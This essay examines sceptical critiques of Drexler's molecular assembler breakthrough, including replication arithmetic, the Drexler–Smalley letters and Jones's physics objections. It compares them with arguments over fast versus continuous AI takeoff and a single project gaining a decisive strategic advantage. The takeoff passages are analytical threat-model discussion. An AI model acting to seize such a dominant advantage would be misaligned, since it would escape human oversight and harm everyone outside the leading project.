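# Skeptical critiques of a sudden assembler breakthrough and their counterparts in arguments for continuous AI takeoff

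## The argument for a sudden assembler breakthrough

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build structures by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision, so that chemical bonds form where a designer has chosen. In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes reagents and the molecules meet through random motion. The nearest thing in nature to an assembler is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins by linking amino acids in the order specified by messenger RNA. A ribosome makes only proteins, while the proposed assembler would work with a far wider range of materials, including stiff, diamond-like ones, and could make the parts for another assembler.

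The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described cheap manufacturing, machines that repair cells and easy access to space. He called the arrival of the first general, self-replicating assembler the assembler breakthrough, and argued that it could give the state that achieved it a "decisive military force" with unprecedented speed. Chemists, physicists and economists have attacked different steps of that argument. Writers on artificial intelligence have a similar dispute. Some expect AI that can improve AI to pass quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, leaving its owner dominant. Others expect a run of modest improvements, with many firms and countries sharing the gains, and several of their objections closely resemble those economists raised against the assembler breakthrough.

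### Five premises

Drexler did not set out his case as a numbered argument, but the military conclusion seems to depend on five premises:

1. An assembler is physically possible.
2. Engineers can reach it from present technology.
3. Its arrival would be a jump in capability, and not one more modest improvement on the tools before it.
4. Its owner could grow in productive power without the rest of the economy.
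5. Rivals could not catch up in time to matter.

Premises 1 and 2 concern chemistry, physics and engineering. The other three concern economics and strategy, so a reader can accept the first two and still reject the conclusion. If premise 4 is false, for instance, the owner of the first assembler might still have to wait on suppliers like any other manufacturer.

Drexler made broad claims about what assemblers could do, though not as broad as his critics sometimes suppose. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of the field by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, points out that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading, and that Drexler wrote plainly that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. He repeated the point decades later in a conversation that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2015) summarised.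 In the same conversation, he said *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative standard of proof and covered a wider range of possibilities than *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical work, which argued that a narrower set of manufacturing systems was feasible in principle. The difference matters for the military argument, which comes from *Engines of Creation*.

Drexler proposed biochemistry as the route from present technology to assemblers. Engineers would learn to design proteins that act as machine parts, then use the resulting protein machines to build a crude first assembler. That assembler would help build better ones, and the protein machines would promptly become obsolete.

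### The replication sum

The claim about speed starts from a piece of arithmetic in chapter 4. Drexler imagined a replicator, meaning an assembler together with whatever else it would need to copy itself, including a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. He put the total at under 150 million atoms and then assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin for error. In the passage, which Freitas and Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the replicator places a million atoms a second. One copy therefore takes

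10^9 atoms ÷ 10^6 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds,

or a little under seventeen minutes, about the time a bacterium needs under good conditions. A single machine working alone for ten hours, which is 36,000 seconds, would turn out 36 copies. But each copy starts copying too. The population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after t seconds it stands at

N(t) = 2^(t/1,000).

After ten hours that is 2^36, or 68,719,476,736: about 69 billion machines.

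If their atoms are mostly carbon, the 69 billion replicators would together weigh a little over a milligram. Eight hours later, at the same rate of doubling, they would weigh about a ton. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the doubling continued, but added that their bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then.

The bottle is the assumption that matters most to the military argument, because somebody has to make the right molecules, purify them and deliver them before the first copy begins. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also includes a later version of the design, in which each replicator floats in a special chemical bath, draws fuel and raw-material molecules from it, and builds its copy inside itself in a vacuum. These replicators, too, can multiply only as far as the bath allows. The sum therefore gives the rate at which assemblers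 might turn prepared feedstock into more assemblers, but not the rate at which the feedstock could be produced. Premise 4 requires the owner to produce the feedstock as well, starting from ores, air, seawater or whatever else is available.

The calculation leaves out energy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that placing each atom takes one electronvolt, an amount typical of chemical reactions. The first ten hours of growth would then take only about eleven joules. Growth to a ton would take about eight billion joules, half of it in the last 1,000 seconds, which requires an average of about four megawatts. Somebody must supply this power and remove the waste heat, and both tasks double with every generation.

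The formula also assumes that every copy works. If only a fraction p of the copies work, the base of the exponent falls from 2 to 1 + p, and the population after ten hours is (1 + p)^36. That is still 11 billion if nine copies in ten work, and about 2.2 million if half do. Each single operation must be far more reliable than this, because a replicator contains a billion atoms. If any misplaced atom ruined the machine, an error rate of one in a billion would leave 37 percent of copies sound and give some 79,000 machines after ten hours. At one error in a hundred million, the population would hardly grow at all. These figures describe the worst case, since a real design would presumably tolerate many misplaced atoms, or detect and correct them. Drexler did propose redundant instructions and repair mechanisms for replicators, but he meant them to prevent mutation in the stored program, which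 is a separate problem from misplaced atoms in the structure.

The copying time matters less than one might expect. If each copy took ten times as long, the 69 billionth machine would arrive after a little over four days instead of ten hours, and no rival would gain much from the delay. If each copy took a month, the same 36 doublings would take three years, which might give a rival ample time to respond. The conclusion can hold despite a large error in the arm's estimated speed, but it is much less secure if feedstock, power or repair limits the rate of copying.

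### From replicators to a decisive force

Sixty-nine billion replicators would not by themselves give a state an army, so Drexler's argument in chapter 11 also relies on generality and design-ahead. Generality means that the machines that copy themselves could, with new instructions, make aircraft, sensors, computers and weapons, so a state would not need a separate industry for each. Design-ahead is the practice of designing products before the machine that can build them exists. Engineers already know the physical laws that govern molecular parts, so in principle they can design and simulate a device years before anyone can make it.

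Together, these remove most of the delays between an invention and its military use. After an ordinary invention, engineers spend years on prototypes, and firms then spend years building factories and training people to run them. In Drexler's picture, the designs are ready when the first assembler works, and the factories build themselves. The claim of "unprecedented speed" rests entirely on these two differences. Premise 3 is vulnerable because a design that nobody has been able to test may fail when somebody builds it, and each failure restores some of the delay that design-ahead was supposed to remove.

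Drexler called whoever first developed replicating assemblers the "leading force" and presumed that a government or group of governments would control it. He thought its advantage would differ in kind from a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons can smash armies and spread terror, he wrote in *Engines of Creation*, but they cannot directly occupy territory or rule people. An aggressive state with nanotechnology and AI, he argued, could seize and govern a country or exterminate its people, however much they resisted.

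Drexler thought the leading force would probably gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". If the outcome of an arms race then looked doubtful, it would probably use its strength to make sure no opponent caught up. Premise 5 therefore requires that the lead last long enough for the leader to act and that the leader be willing to act. Someone who expects a democratic government to hesitate, as Drexler's own hopes for liberal institutions might suggest, can accept the first requirement and doubt the second.

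Much of chapter 11 describes how a well-meaning leader could stretch the interval. It could hand out limited assemblers, programmed to make only certain things and to copy themselves a fixed number of times or never. It could give researchers sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. With wealth and research tools freely available, other groups would have less reason to develop assemblers on their own. The leader could also destroy the records of the protein designs behind the first assemblers. Drexler described all of these as delaying tactics and conceded that independent efforts would eventually succeed. The leader would use the extra time to build what he called active shields, automated defences that would work somewhat like an immune system. Dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than shields against them, just as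 a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so he expected a period of danger however well the leader prepared.

*Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991) by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a hypothetical race that is more crowded than the one in Drexler's earlier book. Japan leads, Europe follows, and the United States trails both but is gaining speed through its resources and its skill in software. Smaller efforts advance steadily but cannot keep pace with these three. All sides start military programmes, some of them secret, and the strategists who study the technology are shaken. The danger is much the same as in the earlier book, but three large powers are now close competitors, and it is less clear that any of them would have the time that premise 5 requires.

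*Engines of Creation* also makes an argument that is hard to reconcile with a sudden breakthrough. In chapter 12, Drexler argued that a worldwide ban on nanotechnology would be very hard to negotiate, because "modern biochemistry leads in small steps to nanotechnology" and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits. But if every step is useful, many groups have a reason to take it, and several would probably arrive at about the same time. This argument is compatible with a sudden breakthrough only if the last small step has a disproportionately large effect. It may have one, because a machine that can make 99 percent of its own parts still depends on an outside factory for the rest, while a machine that makes all of them does not, and the technical distance between the two may be short. Premise 3 therefore does not require a leap in technique, provided that a small advance can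 cross a threshold in what the technique allows.

### AI and the meaning of takeoff

In chapter 11, Drexler made a parallel claim about AI, that AI systems able to build better AI systems could bring a breakthrough of their own. These systems would multiply the ability to design, whereas assemblers multiply hardware. He also linked the two breakthroughs, arguing that if the leading force used automated engineering systems a million times faster than human engineers for a single year, it could build active shields on the basis of "a million years' worth of engineering advance". Faster thinking makes engineering proportionally faster only to the extent that the work consists of thinking, or of experiments that the machines can speed up to match. Drexler also believed that computer technology, like biochemistry, leads to its goal in small steps.

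Writers on AI now call the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, or to an economy that AI has transformed, a takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on it, restated his argument in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) with a simple formula:

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

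Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. If the system does its own research, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, like the replicators in the bottle. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom expected effort to rise and difficulty to fall during the takeoff, and concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. Grace did not think her reconstruction of the argument held.

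Bostrom's case has a counterpart to design-ahead, which AI researchers call an overhang. An overhang occurs when a resource, such as computing hardware or written text, has accumulated before any software can use it, so the first capable software can improve quickly. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* replied that such overhangs are one-off events. A stock of finished blueprints is also a one-off advantage, because it speeds up the first products but engineers then have to return to designing.

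People who disagree about takeoff are often answering different questions. They may be asking when it will begin, how abruptly it will happen, or how many actors will hold the resulting power. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the one before, however fast the sequence runs. A discontinuity is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. Grace took up the third question, the distribution of power, a week later in *Superintelligence 7*. The possibilities range from a single project gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, to a distributed takeoff in which no firm or country pulls far ahead.

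Timing, abruptness and concentration are separate questions. AI could arrive soon and improve continuously, or arrive late and all at once. Abruptness and concentration do influence each other, since a sudden jump gives rivals less warning, but neither implies the other. The capability gained in a jump could spread within weeks if its developers published the method or somebody stole it. A continuous takeoff could still leave one project dominant if it finished within the lead time, which is the time the next group needs to reach the same capability. In the bottle example, where the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, a rival who starts ten hours late has one machine when the leader has 69 billion, even though no single doubling was a discontinuity.

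For assemblers, premises 1 and 2 concern whether and when one could be built, premise 3 concerns how abrupt the breakthrough would be, and premises 4 and 5 concern how many parties would control it. The chemist Richard Smalley attacked premise 1, denying that a machine could place atoms as an assembler must. The physicist Richard Jones doubted that rigid machinery suits conditions at the nanometre scale, which counts against both the kind of assembler in premise 1 and the path to it in premise 2. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson judged that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but objected to Drexler's further claims outside physical science. He disputes the sudden jump in premise 3 and the self-sufficient growth in premise 4. Writers on AI seem to have given the fullest discussion of premise 5, which concerns whether rivals could catch up.

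## Is an assembler physically possible? The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Chemical objections to the assembler predate Smalley's. In the summer of 1990, the American magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a debate between Drexler and Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist with a degree in chemistry. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) complained that Drexler treated atoms like a model-maker's wooden sticks and styrofoam balls. He argued that a robot arm could probably pick up a single atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but that releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. Groups of atoms would be easier to release, but to hold a group the arm would have to bond with it or enclose it in a molecular cage, and a protein that carries fragments by bonding can usually carry only one or two kinds. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could design an arm to bond with whatever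 fragment a job required.

Drexler replied that assemblers would generally not build one atom at a time, and admitted that his language had sometimes suggested it. An arm would bring a reactive group of atoms to the workpiece, and each reaction would add one or several atoms. The arm would carry interchangeable tools with a standard handle, and a few tools could make many products through long series of simple steps. Garfinkel objected that this restated the question, since in biology nearly every fragment needs its own specially shaped protein. Drexler answered that a limited set of tools would suffice in much the way it does in organic synthesis, living organisms and home workshops. His answer relied on these analogies and did not specify which reactions the tools would perform.

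Drexler and Garfinkel did argue over one particular molecule. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, had told Garfinkel that some ring-shaped structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer could not exist. One of them resembled cyclobutadiene, a square ring of four carbon atoms that starts to react with other rings of its kind at about 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that a ring fixed inside a machine would never meet another, and that the ring survives at room temperature when bulky side-chains keep others away. According to Drexler, Danheiser agreed with this by telephone. Drexler's point is a good one, because a molecule's stability depends partly on what it can bump into. A machine that controls every encounter could therefore use structures that a chemist cannot keep in a flask. Garfinkel remained unconvinced. He also thought such disputes could not settle much,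 because nobody can prove that something cannot exist, and Drexler could always propose another arrangement of atoms if one failed.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley was a more formidable opponent. He had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-like carbon molecules, and was a leading advocate of government spending on nanoscale research. His article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* appeared in Scientific American in September 2001, with a subtitle that gave "never" as the answer to how soon Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would arrive.

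Part of the article is arithmetic, which the philosopher Otávio Bueno reproduces in his study of the dispute, *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*. Suppose a single assembler places a billion atoms a second. A mole of product, which Smalley took to weigh about 30 grams, contains 6 × 10^23 atoms, so the job takes

6 × 10^23 atoms ÷ 10^9 atoms per second = 6 × 10^14 seconds,

or 19 million years. If the machine consists of a billion atoms and can copy itself, however, each copy takes one second. After a minute there are 2^60 machines, about a billion billion, which together could turn out 50 kilograms of product a second. Smalley concluded that an assembler would be useless for manufacturing unless it could replicate.

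The calculation is correct, and it is more favorable to Drexler than his own figures because Smalley's assembler works a thousand times as fast as the one in *Engines of Creation*. At Drexler's rate of a million atoms a second, a single machine would need 19 billion years to make the mole, longer than the age of the universe, and the sixty doublings would take nearly seventeen hours.

Smalley objected that no such machine could do the chemistry. In passages that Hal Finney (2001) copied to an internet mailing list, Smalley explained that the electrons bonding one atom to another respond to the position and identity of every nearby atom, so an arm that inserts a new atom must also control the atoms already there. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his estimate that an ordinary reaction involves five to fifteen atoms within a region about a nanometre across. If each atom needs its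 own manipulator, the manipulators will not fit, because they are also made of atoms. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. The sticky fingers problem was Garfinkel's point about release, that the atom will stick to the hand carrying it, so the hand will often be unable to let go in the right place. Smalley considered both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

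The fat fingers argument assumes that something must hold every atom near the reaction. Ordinary chemistry is evidence against this, since a chemist holds none of the atoms in a flask and a well-chosen reaction still gives mostly the intended product. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, answered that many reactions have only two reactants, so an experimenter can fix one to a surface and move the other with a single tip. But Smalley was counting atoms, and two molecules can rearrange a dozen of them when they meet, so this answer works only for reactions in which the remaining atoms move into place without being held. Freitas and Merkle also proposed using conventional chemistry to make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, which the machine would only have to join. Ribosomes similarly join amino acids into proteins with every atom in its place, without handling the atoms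 one by one.

Stickiness does not stop a tool from releasing an atom if the workpiece holds the atom more tightly, or if the tool can loosen its own grip. Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle published a quantum-chemical calculation of such a case in 1998, which the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes. Their tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond. It moves the carbon onto a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where the carbon inserts itself without crossing an energy barrier. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one half of the double bond and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind. This was a calculation for one reaction on one surface, not an experiment. It is still evidence against the claim that stickiness cannot be avoided, but a single example does not refute Smalley's weaker claim that release would "often" be impossible.

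Freitas and Merkle thought the ribosome refuted both objections, because it builds by position and has neither problem. They saw no clear reason why proteins should be the only class of structure a machine could build this way. But a ribosome repeats one kind of bond-forming reaction, in water, with about twenty kinds of building block. It shows that no universal law forbids positional assembly, but gives only modest support to the idea of building diamond.

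### The letters of 2003

On 16 April 2003 Drexler answered with an open letter to Smalley, which he also sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. When no reply had come by July, he published a second, *Toward closure*, which compared Smalley's 2001 objection with two of his other statements. In 1999 Smalley had told the US Senate that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time", and in March 2003 he had told a presidential advisory council much the same. Drexler asked whether he had withdrawn his objection. Smalley's statements may have been consistent, because the phrase can mean either deciding where each atom ends up in the product, which chemists and cells already do, or gripping each atom and its neighbours separately during the reaction. Drexler said he had only ever proposed the former.

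*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the April letter that December with three more letters. Baum (2003) introduced them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* and noted that Smalley's objections were not only scientific, since he believed talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

In the opening letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. "Like enzymes and ribosomes," he wrote, proposed assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". He said his proposal had always been to position reactive molecules mechanically and let them react. That is a fair account of his technical papers, but it is less fair to Smalley, given what Drexler had conceded to Garfinkel about his own language thirteen years earlier.

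Smalley apologised for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had started him on his own work in nanotechnology. He took Drexler to have agreed that fingers for single atoms were impossible, and argued that reactive molecules would be even harder to handle because each has several atoms to control. He then asked what the assembler would use instead of fingers. He understood Drexler to have written that it would use something "like enzymes and ribosomes", and agreed that such a machine could do precise chemistry. But he asked where the enzymes would come from, and how the machine would choose the right one, detect when it was damaged, and correct errors. Smalley said that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or anything that water destroys. He said a machine that worked without water would need a kind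 of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

Bueno calls this Smalley's dilemma. It begins with a misreading, which Bueno repeats. Drexler had compared assemblers with enzymes only in that neither has fingers. He had not said that assemblers would contain enzymes or work as enzymes do. Smalley's claim about water was also wrong as he stated it. The Foresight Institute, of which Drexler was chairman, later pointed out that Zaks and Klibanov had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and that some act on vapours with no liquid. Drexler, quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, called Smalley's understanding "19 years out of date". The correction helps Drexler less than he suggested, because an enzyme in a dry solvent still does an enzyme's job, and nobody had shown one building a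 crystal of silicon.

Drexler's second letter described a factory and did not raise the point about solvents. The factory would contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Computers would control it, conveyors would carry the parts, and devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones until the product was big enough to see. Drexler treated Smalley's questions about damage and errors as matters of systems engineering and referred him to *Nanosystems* for answers, including spare components and wide margins for noise.

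At the smallest scale, the factory would use what Drexler called machine-phase chemistry. In a solution, molecules meet at random, so chemists rely on some parts of a molecule being more reactive than others to form bonds in the right place. In the factory, the machine would control where a bond forms by positioning the reactants. Other groups of atoms, fixed beside the reactive ones, could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. The machine would hold two reactants in the best alignment while their natural vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second. For well-chosen reactants, Drexler expected about a million completed steps a second, with the reliability of computer switching.

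The theory that Drexler cited, transition-state theory, gives a sense of what this requires. A reaction with an energy barrier E proceeds at a rate of roughly

rate = ν × e^(−E/kT),

where ν is the number of attempts a second and kT, the typical thermal energy, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. Suppose there are ten trillion attempts a second and each step lasts a microsecond. If the wanted reaction may fail no more than once in a billion steps, its barrier must be below about 0.34 electronvolts. If an unwanted reaction may happen no more than once in a billion steps, its barrier must be above about 0.95. These are illustrative figures and not Drexler's, but they show how far positional control can go. It prevents reactions with molecules that never come near, as in the case of the square ring. It does not guarantee so wide a gap between the right and wrong reactions of the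 two molecules that the arm has just pushed together.

Smalley took up that point in the closing letter. A robot arm would certainly produce a reaction, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Reacting molecules follow a path through a space with many dimensions, while the arm moves in only a few. By his figures, fifteen atoms have 45 coordinates, while a rigid tool has six, three for position and three for orientation. Smalley thought that to control the rest, the tool would need a large group of other atoms arranged around the reactants to guide them together. This group would be very like an enzyme and, like an enzyme, would need a liquid. Drexler had said that if some conditions gave the wrong product, one could choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable conditions and products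 could be anything but "a very, very short list".

This is much better than the fat-fingers objection but a much weaker claim, because Smalley no longer maintained that positioning molecules could never produce a chosen reaction, only that it would seldom do so reliably. The two men were closer on the need for an enzyme-like tool than their tone suggests, since Drexler had proposed surrounding the reactants with fixed groups of atoms. They still disagreed about whether such surroundings could work without a liquid, and for how many reactions.

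Neither man produced evidence on the number. Drexler's letter named no reaction. The magazine printed a diagram of the carbon-depositing tool beside it, but Smalley did not discuss the diagram. Smalley inferred that Drexler privately agreed with him because Drexler had not given a working strategy, but that does not follow. He finished by describing a talk he had given to about 700 school pupils near Houston, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Nearly half of the thirty best essays the pupils had written for the talk assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

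### Verdicts on the exchange

The Foresight Institute declared that Smalley had conceded the central scientific issue. He had dropped the demand for a finger on every atom, but he had not accepted that a dry machine could make a useful range of things. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and society, wrote that nobody had managed to sustain a scientific case against Drexler since he set out his ideas rigorously a dozen years before. Richard Jones, one of the sceptics, thought Smalley had not refuted Drexler. In his blog post *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, he nevertheless expected the programme in *Nanosystems* to run into serious trouble, chiefly over thermal noise and surface forces.

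Bueno argues that the exchange could not have ended in agreement because the two men lacked common standards. Drexler, an engineer who designed on paper, counted a device as possible if it broke no known law of physics. Smalley wanted effects that someone could produce and control in a laboratory. Bueno finds similar differences in their theories, concepts and methods. He calls the two positions incommensurable, meaning that nobody can judge one by the standards of the other without assuming what is in dispute. He finds that both men relied on instruments such as advanced microscopes, and for that reason he considers Smalley's demand for detectable results the more adequate approach. He adds that this does not prove Smalley's criticism of Drexler correct.

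The diagnosis explains the tone of the letters better than their content. Bueno describes Drexler's theories as mechanical and Smalley's as chemical, and concedes in a note that this is "a bit rough". The distinction is rougher than Bueno concedes, because Drexler appealed to transition-state theory and Merkle to quantum chemistry, and Smalley rejected neither. Both sides could have agreed to choose a specific reaction, calculate the barriers to the intended and unintended products, and then try it with a microscope tip. They disagreed about how much the calculation would prove before anyone had done the experiment.

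In *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?* (2004), the historian and philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent traces the dispute to rival ideas of what a machine is. Drexler's machine is made of rigid, passive parts that a program directs into place. Chemists such as Smalley and George Whitesides of Harvard also spoke of nanomachines, but they meant molecules that move and combine through their own interactions. Whitesides hoped to do without assemblers by designing components that assemble themselves. Bensaude-Vincent considers the two views irreconcilable. That may be true of the finished machines, but the plans for building them overlap, because Drexler's second letter proposed self-assembly as the first stage toward his factory.

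Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, describe magazines like *Chemical & Engineering News* as "para-scientific" media, which have close ties to scientific journals but also address other readers. They argue that such media enlisted Drexler and Smalley in an effort that reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed views, and that the resulting controversy drew readers and influenced policy and research. Baum's introduction to the exchange supports their account. He asked whether devices that position atoms and molecules for precise reactions "in almost any environment" are physically possible, and he credited Drexler's assemblers with the ability to build anything. A reader could answer no to that question and still believe in a machine that works in a vacuum and builds in one material.

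### A universal assembler or a useful one

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, the physicist Philip Moriarty thinks Smalley raised some important criticisms but misunderstood key aspects of Drexler's proposal. Moriarty also thinks *Nanosystems* makes a "careful and clever choice" of the kind of system that mechanosynthesis requires, with proper attention to how surfaces behave. But he has never understood why anyone then claims that the same schemes extend to practically every element in the periodic table.

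The letters ran together two claims, and Smalley's objection is strong against the claim that a universal assembler is possible. Such a machine would need reliable reactions for metals, semiconductors, glasses and all other materials, and success with carbon is little evidence of success with copper, whose atoms bond quite differently. Drexler replied that solution chemistry and chemical vapour deposition, which grows solids from reactive gases, already make metals, semiconductors and diamond. He was right, and dry chemistry is not new. But depositing a metal film over a whole surface is different from adding one atom at a chosen site, and chemists would have to find the site-by-site version of each process separately.

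Useful mechanosynthesis needs far less. A ribosome performs only a few kinds of reaction, yet a chain of only a hundred amino acids can take 20^100, or about 10^130, different forms. Drexler had made the general point to Garfinkel that a long enough series of simple operations can produce something complex. What a machine can build depends on which reactions it can perform. A machine that could build only stiff hydrocarbons might make bearings, gears and the rods of a mechanical computer. To copy itself, it would also have to make its own arms and the reactive tips of its tools, some of which might need other elements.

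Premise 1 of the military argument falls between the two claims. It requires an assembler that can make all its own parts and a good range of weapons, but not one that can build everything, which Drexler had disclaimed in *Engines of Creation*. Smalley gave reasons to doubt that an assembler could carry out enough different reactions to do this, and Drexler gave reasons to think it might, but neither listed the reactions needed. When the US National Research Council reviewed the subject three years later, the available evidence was still mostly calculations.

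### What the letters left out

Almost nothing in the exchange concerns how suddenly assemblers would arrive. Smalley's calculation about replication comes closest, but it describes what a working assembler could do, not how long anyone would take to build one or how far behind the next laboratory would be. Drexler likewise described a finished factory when he argued that moving parts a million times smaller can operate a million times as often, so a factory full of them would produce a million times as much for its weight. He also said that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament", assuming that a country arriving late could not catch up.

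The factory that Drexler described in 2003 could build more factories, so exponential growth was still possible without free-roaming replicators. Their absence might reassure the pupils near Houston, but a state's rivals would have much the same reason to worry about factories that multiply under its control.

Drexler again proposed reaching the factory in stages, this time starting from self-assembled machines that work in solution. He called this a "multistage systems engineering effort" but did not say how long the stages would take or whether the last would be more abrupt than the others. Smalley's short list is also relevant to the pace of development, though he did not use it that way. If chemists had to discover reliable reactions one at a time, the first machine to place molecules might make only a few simple hydrocarbons, and its owner would have publishable results long before having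 a usable weapon.

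## Could rigid nanomachines be built and run? Richard Jones's critique

Drexler proposed making machine parts from diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like carbon. Even if chemists found enough reliable reactions to build gears and bearings from it, the parts would still have to keep their shape, fit together and run without seizing up or overheating. Richard Jones, an experimental polymer physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought supporters of the assembler had greatly underestimated how hard this would be.

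Jones did not say that rigid nanomachines were impossible. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a summary of his position on his blog, Soft Machines, he called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book without obvious errors, and accepted that its proposals do not obviously break physical laws. He objected that many vital components were still "black boxes", and that later research had overtaken some of Drexler's estimates. IEEE Spectrum overstated his position when it ran an article by him in 2008, announcing on its contents page that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". As the Foresight Institute noted in *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, the article's own subtitle claimed only that such robots would be "more bio than bot".

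### Soft machines and hard ones

In an article for Physics World (2004), Jones divided nanotechnology into incremental, evolutionary and radical kinds. Incremental nanotechnology improves a material by controlling its fine structure, for example by adding tiny clay particles to stiffen a plastic. Evolutionary nanotechnology makes small devices that perform a task, such as detecting pollutants. Radical nanotechnology, which was Drexler's goal, would make complete machines that work with atomic precision. The stain-resistant trousers and improved sun creams on sale in 2004 were incremental, and Jones thought the gap between them and the popular picture of nanotechnology was almost surreal.

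Jones shared Drexler's radical goal but concluded that, of the ways to reach it, Drexler's rigid machines were "the least likely to deliver results". Engineers could instead shrink the etched silicon machines that already trigger airbags, borrow working parts from cells, or copy cells' methods in synthetic materials. He expected borrowing to give results soonest. Carlo Montemagno and Harold Craighead had already mounted biological rotary motors on nickel posts 200 nanometres high and attached a tiny propeller to each. The propellers turned when they added ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel.

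Drexler and Jones both used the living cell as evidence. Drexler had argued that cells prove molecular machines are possible, and that engineers who design deliberately and build with diamond should outdo evolution, which has only soft materials and chance. Jones accepted the proof but thought it applied only to machines that work as cells do. Proteins move by changing shape, and many molecules in a cell reach their destination because other molecules jostle them there. Gearboxes use neither process. Jones also thought evolution had adapted life so well to physics at this scale that engineers would struggle to beat it.

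Drexler objected by email that Jones had not shown this, because evolution had no opportunity to produce machines that work without water. Jones replied that calling something optimised makes sense only in relation to a particular environment. He would not rule out rigid machines in a near-perfect vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero, but he cared more about ordinary conditions, partly because medical uses require them. A commenter on the blog said the three-degree figure was irrelevant, since Drexler had designed for room temperature.

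Drexler's objection seems sound. Natural selection can reach a design only through a series of organisms that each survive, so the absence of diamond gears in nature is weak evidence against them. But for the same reason, the success of cells does little to show that such gears would work, and this was the more important half of Jones's argument.

Freitas and Merkle gave a different defence in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They wrote that cells do contain recognisable struts, motors and bearings, and that a machine that must move parts faces similar problems at any size. They compared two ways to move a tool over a range of 100 nanometres. A piezoelectric crystal, which changes length under a voltage, might stretch by one percent, so it would have to be 10,000 nanometres long. A jointed arm could cover the same range and be only 200 or 300 nanometres long. This is a good reason to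 design the machine with an arm, but it doesn't show that the joints would work.

### Viscosity, jostling and stickiness

Jones's physical argument starts with three effects that engineers of large machines can mostly ignore. His 2004 article gave no figures for them, but a spherical submarine 100 nanometres across, travelling through water at ten micrometres a second, illustrates their size.

The Reynolds number compares a moving object's inertia with the drag of the fluid around it:

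Re = density × speed × length ÷ viscosity.

The Reynolds number is about a million for a human swimmer and about one millionth for this submarine. If the motor stopped, the submarine would coast for less than a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom, so any propulsion that relies on gliding between strokes would fail.

Water molecules also strike the submarine from all sides, and the blows never quite balance. This is Brownian motion. The distance it carries a sphere of radius r along any one direction in time t is typically

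distance = √(2Dt), where D = kT ÷ (6π × viscosity × r).

At room temperature the submarine would drift about three micrometres in a second, or thirty times its own length. The same blows would also turn it, so it would lose its heading in less than a thousandth of a second, before its motor had carried it ten nanometres. Real self-propelled particles show the same pattern in experiments. Jones (2009) explained in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology* that these particles move briefly in a straight line and then wander at random, and that the straight stretch shortens steeply as the particle gets smaller.

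The third effect is the attraction between surfaces. For a sphere of radius R at a small distance d from a flat wall, the van der Waals force, which acts between all molecules, is roughly

force = A × R ÷ (6d²),

where A depends on the materials and is often near 10^-19 joules. At a distance of 0.3 nanometres, the wall would pull the submarine with about nine billionths of a newton. That is some 500 million times the weight of a diamond sphere of this size, and Brownian motion would be far too weak to shake it loose. Jones expected a nanosubmarine to stick to the first surface it met.

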